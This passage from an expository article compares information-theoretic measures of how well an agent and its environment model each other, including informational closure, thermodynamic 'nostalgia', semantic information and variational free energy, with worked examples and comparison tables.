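The shares also don't show what causes what. For example, somebody could set a switch in a greenhouse each morning by tossing a coin. A heater would make the greenhouse warm or cold to match the switch, and a second coin toss would decide whether the air is wet or dry. The switch and the greenhouse would have the same two shares as the agent and the weather, but here the environment responds to the agent. A measure has to use time or intervention to distinguish these cases.

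### Informational closure

In 2006 Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure based on how much new information flows into a system at each step. If a system already has a good model of its surroundings, the surroundings should add little to what its own state predicts. Let $S_n$ and $E_n$ be the states of the system and the environment at step $n$. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, is the number of bits by which $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z$. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, call a system informationally closed if

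$$I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n) = 0.$$

A stone that never changes meets this condition trivially, because predicting it requires no information about anything else. The non-trivial version therefore also requires the system to carry information about its environment. Its score is

$$I(S_{n+1};E_n) - I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n).$$

The first term is the amount of information the environment's present state gives about the system's next state. The second is the amount it gives when the system's own present state is already known. The table gives both terms, in bits, for four simple systems.

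| System | Environment | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone that never changes | anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clock that shows "day" and "night" in turn, correctly | day and night in strict alternation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A thermometer that shows the previous day's A | the example weather | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| A lamp that switches on or off whenever a coin lands heads | coin tosses | 0 | 1 | −1 |

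The clock is closed and has a high score, so it fits the idea of a system that models its environment. The thermometer isn't closed, because each day's weather adds 0.469 bits of information that the last reading didn't contain. The lamp's score is negative because its next state can't be predicted at all from the coin alone or from its present state alone, but is determined by the two together. This is called synergy. Synergy lowers the score in Krakauer and colleagues' formula, although they expect the score to be high where an organism and its environment are related in this way.

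A high score doesn't show that a system has an internal model. Suppose we replace the clock with a panel that shows whether it was light or dark one step earlier. Because day and night alternate without fail, the panel's current display determines its next one, so the panel also scores 1. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a closed system can still depend causally on its environment. An eclipse would distinguish the panel from the clock, because only the panel would respond to it.

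We can also swap the roles, treating the weather as the system and the thermometer as its environment. The thermometer's display today shows yesterday's A, which carries 0.320 bits about tomorrow's A. Today's weather already contains all of that information, so the weather is non-trivially closed with respect to the thermometer, while the thermometer isn't closed with respect to the weather. By this test alone, the weather would be the better candidate for having a model of the other, even though the thermometer has no effect on it.

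The closure condition also applies to coarse-graining. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) applies it to a simplified process and the detailed process beneath it. The simplified process is closed if, once its current state is known, knowing the detailed state does not help predict its next state. For the states that occur, this is the same as the lumpability condition.

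Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tried the measure on a system that clearly learns: a counter that records how often each outcome of a random process has come up, which is all a Bayesian needs to estimate the probabilities. They used the original version of the measure, which includes the environment's whole past. For their counter, it equals the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of one observation. With a fair coin, the measure is 0 after one toss, 1.7 bits after ten and 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it grows without limit. But every toss changes the counts in a way that can't be predicted from the earlier counts, so the counter never becomes closed.

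Biehl and Kanai hold the coin's probabilities fixed in the calculation, which makes the tosses independent, so the counts carry no information about the next toss. All the bits in the score are about past tosses, so its growth doesn't measure how much the counter has learned about the coin.

### Memory that doesn't help prediction

Still and colleagues show that such memory has a cost in energy when a changing signal drives a physical system. Their system is in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature $T$, as a molecule in a cell is. At each step the signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ while the system is still in state $s_t$, and then the system responds. Its memory is the information that $s_t$ carries about the present signal, and its predictive power is the information that $s_t$ carries about the next one. The difference determines the average amount of work that the system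 wastes while the signal changes:

$$\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle = k_B T \ln 2\,\big[\,I(s_t;x_t) - I(s_t;x_{t+1})\,\big],$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and the information is in bits. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia".

Information about a fluctuating signal is a physical resource, because a suitable engine could use it to extract up to $k_B T\ln 2$ of work per bit. If the signal changes before the system has used this information, some of it no longer applies, and the system can no longer extract work from that part.

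Suppose the example weather drove a molecule-sized device in this way. If the device stored feature A, it would have 1 bit of memory and 0.531 bits of predictive power, so it would waste the energy equivalent of 0.469 bits a day. Storing B as well would raise the waste to 1.469 bits a day without improving any forecast. At room temperature, 0.469 bits corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the energy released by one molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells. The waste could matter to a molecular machine, but it is negligible for a person or a computer.

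The system may waste more energy while it responds to the signal, so the total nostalgia is a lower limit on the total waste. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation also assumes that the system's free energy (roughly, the energy available for work) never rises as it settles after a change.

Nostalgia measures the unnecessary information a model holds but not the information it lacks, so a device with no memory of its environment gets a perfect score of zero. Still and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, so their result doesn't cover an agent and an environment that influence each other.

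### Information that keeps an agent alive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information that a system needs to continue existing, which they call semantic information. Information that helps an agent predict the next signal may not qualify. To find semantic information, they compare what normally happens to the system with what would happen if someone scrambled its correlations with the environment. For example, a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die if someone moves it to a different forest, while moving rocks between fields hardly changes their chances of crumbling within a year.

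Scrambling replaces the joint distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$ of the system and its environment with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. This makes the two statistically independent without changing how probable each state of the system or the environment is. Viability measures how well the system maintains itself up to some later time, and the value of the information is the viability lost through scrambling. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative entropy of the system's state at that later time, because a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms.

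A partial scramble coarse-grains the environment, so that the system's state no longer depends on differences between the merged states. The amount of semantic information is the fewest bits that leave viability unchanged:

$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\; I_\phi(X_0;Y_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_\phi = V,$$

where $\phi$ is a way of coarse-graining the environment, $I_\phi$ is the mutual information that it preserves, and $V_\phi$ and $V$ are the viabilities with and without scrambling.

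In one example, an agent looks for food that is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to know which of the middle three places has the food. Merging those three leaves possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits of information are accurate but don't affect whether the agent survives.

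Unlike mutual information, semantic information has a direction. A bacterium that follows a food gradient has semantic information about the nutrient solution, but the solution has none about the bacterium, because the measure depends on the bacterium's survival. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would have as many bits about the food as a normal one, but scrambling that information would help it live longer.

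The same method could measure information that the environment has about the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that monitors blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the device counts as part of the person's environment, scrambling its readings would show how much the person depends on them. The method still measures information in both directions by its effect on the person's survival. Measuring each side by its own survival would make sense for two organisms, but less so for an organism and a lawn.

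Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of viability. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so low entropy wouldn't necessarily show whether a system had kept its identity. It is as odd a standard here as it was for Conant and Ashby's regulator. The result also depends on the time period, the starting conditions and where the scientist draws the boundary between system and environment.

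In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) used expected lifetime instead of entropy. They simulated a forager that moves across a plane, burns energy and heads for any food that its sensor detects. They scrambled its information by adding a random error to its heading, spread evenly over a fraction $\eta$ of a full circle. The sensor then provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits each time it detects food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Noise had little or no effect on the forager's expected lifetime up to a critical level, above which the lifetime fell sharply.

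Geometry explains the threshold. Suppose a forager detects food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre of its path. It will reach the food even if its heading is off by up to 5.7 degrees. Specifying a heading that accurately takes about 5 bits, while specifying it perfectly would take infinitely many. So a model may have an infinite gap by one measure but no gap that affects survival. However, Sowinski and colleagues assume that the forager has almost no effect on the food supply, so the influence runs only one way, as in Still and colleagues' work.

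### When both sides adapt

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, simulated an agent and an environment that change each other. They scored the fit between the two by variational free energy, which is different from the free energy of physics. If the agent observes $o$ and has a belief $Q$ about the hidden state $s$ of its environment, the free energy in bits is

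$$F = D\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big) - \log_2 P(o).$$

Here $P$ is the agent's model of how hidden states produce observations. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the belief its model implies. The second term, called the surprise, is the model's loss in predicting the observation. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy is at least as large as the surprise.

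The simulated agent crosses a grid of 64 squares, some open and some closed. It tries to reach a target without stepping on closed squares, but it can see whether a square is open only when it gets there. It counts how often each square has been open or closed. The environment has its own counts, and each visit to a square makes that square more likely to be open later, as footsteps wear a path through long grass.

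Bruineberg and colleagues varied how quickly the agent and the environment changed by giving each smaller or larger starting counts. If an agent starts with a count of 1/8 for both "open" and "closed", a single closed observation raises its probability that the square is closed to 90 per cent. With starting counts of 2, the same observation raises it to only 60 per cent. The environment's starting counts work the same way. The paper's text and captions disagree about some of the environment's values. The table shows the agent's route on its fourth trip and the free energy over 32 trips of 16 moves each.

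| Agent | Environment | Route on the fourth trip | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly | Hardly changes | Follows the existing open path | Lowest of the four |
| Learns quickly | Changes easily | Follows the existing path and misses a shortcut that it opened earlier | Rises sharply at first, then settles |
| Learns slowly | Changes easily | Wears a shortcut by repeatedly taking the direct route | Falls gradually |
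| Learns slowly | Hardly changes | Finds no open path | The agent remains mildly surprised |

The best-scoring pair was one in which the agent did almost all the adapting. When the environment also changed easily, a fast-learning agent's model was always slightly out of date. Mutual adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee a better fit, at least in this simulation, which Bruineberg and colleagues present as a proof of principle.

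They describe the environment as "learning" about the agent, since both sides update their counts by almost the same rule, but they acknowledge that the environment only reacts and forms no expectations about the agent. Their free-energy score applies only to the agent's model. *Extended active inference* gives the environment a free energy of its own, which would provide a second score. This free energy limits how surprising the organism's actions can be under the environment's "model" of the creatures in it.

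An agent can have low free energy even when its model is incomplete. If it stops on an open square, it will see nothing unexpected there, however little it knows about the rest of the grid. It can also lower its free energy by making the world match its expectations, and Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent that does this to a crooked scientist. Free energy also combines misfit with chance, as any average loss does.

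A more basic objection is that the model may belong to the scientist and not to the organism. Bruineberg himself, with other colleagues, argued in 2022 that researchers often move without justification from describing an organism with a statistical model to claiming that the organism uses one. We can read the counts in Biehl and Kanai's counter as a belief about the probabilities of different outcomes, but the counter only adds one to a total each time, and the belief does not affect what it does next. Biehl and Kanai say that the modelling is "just" an interpretation. In the worn path example, anyone who treats the agent's counts as beliefs simply because of how they change would have to say that the grass has beliefs too.

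Despite this objection, scientists can use free energy as a score to compare how well different models account for an organism's observations and behaviour. But a good score wouldn't show that the organism contains the model. Richens and colleagues' method of inferring a model from an agent's choices would provide stronger evidence of that.

### One number or several?

The measures answer different questions and need different data.

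| Measure | What it counts | Direction | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of entropy | How much of each side's state the other fixes | Two numbers, but no sign of cause | Many joint observations of both sides |
| Non-trivial closure | Information about the environment, minus what is new to the system | One score for each side | Long records of both sides over time |
| Nostalgia | Memory that doesn't help predict the next signal | Only the system's memory of a signal it doesn't affect | The system's state with the present and next signals |
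| Semantic information | Bits that the system needs for survival | Depends on whose survival counts | Experiments or a simulation, and a measure of viability |
| Free energy | Surprise, plus any error in the agent's inference | Agent's model of the environment, or the reverse with a second model | An explicit model of the agent's beliefs |

The first three measures need only observations, but the number of joint states grows quickly with the number of features. An agent and an environment with ten binary features each have about a million joint states, and a researcher would have to estimate the probability of each one or make simplifying assumptions. Semantic information also needs interventions. A field biologist can blindfold an animal or move it, but can't easily scramble one chosen part of what it knows.

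There appears to be no single accepted measure of how incompletely an agent and its environment model each other. Even for semantic information alone, Sowinski and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no formal theory was widely accepted or applied. Wolpert's limit of 1/4 on the product of two predictors' accuracies covers how well each predicts the other, but it applies to devices that answer yes-or-no questions about each other under particular conditions.

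It is easy enough to define a single number. We could divide the mutual information by the joint entropy of both sides:

$$\frac{I(M;E)}{H(M,E)}.$$

This equals 1 only if each side completely determines the other, and it is 1/2 for the agent that copies A. It can never exceed the smaller side's entropy divided by the larger side's. For an agent with 10 bits in an environment with 1,000, the maximum is 0.01, even if every bit in the agent exactly copies something outside it. For most agents, the number would mainly reflect how much bigger the environment is.
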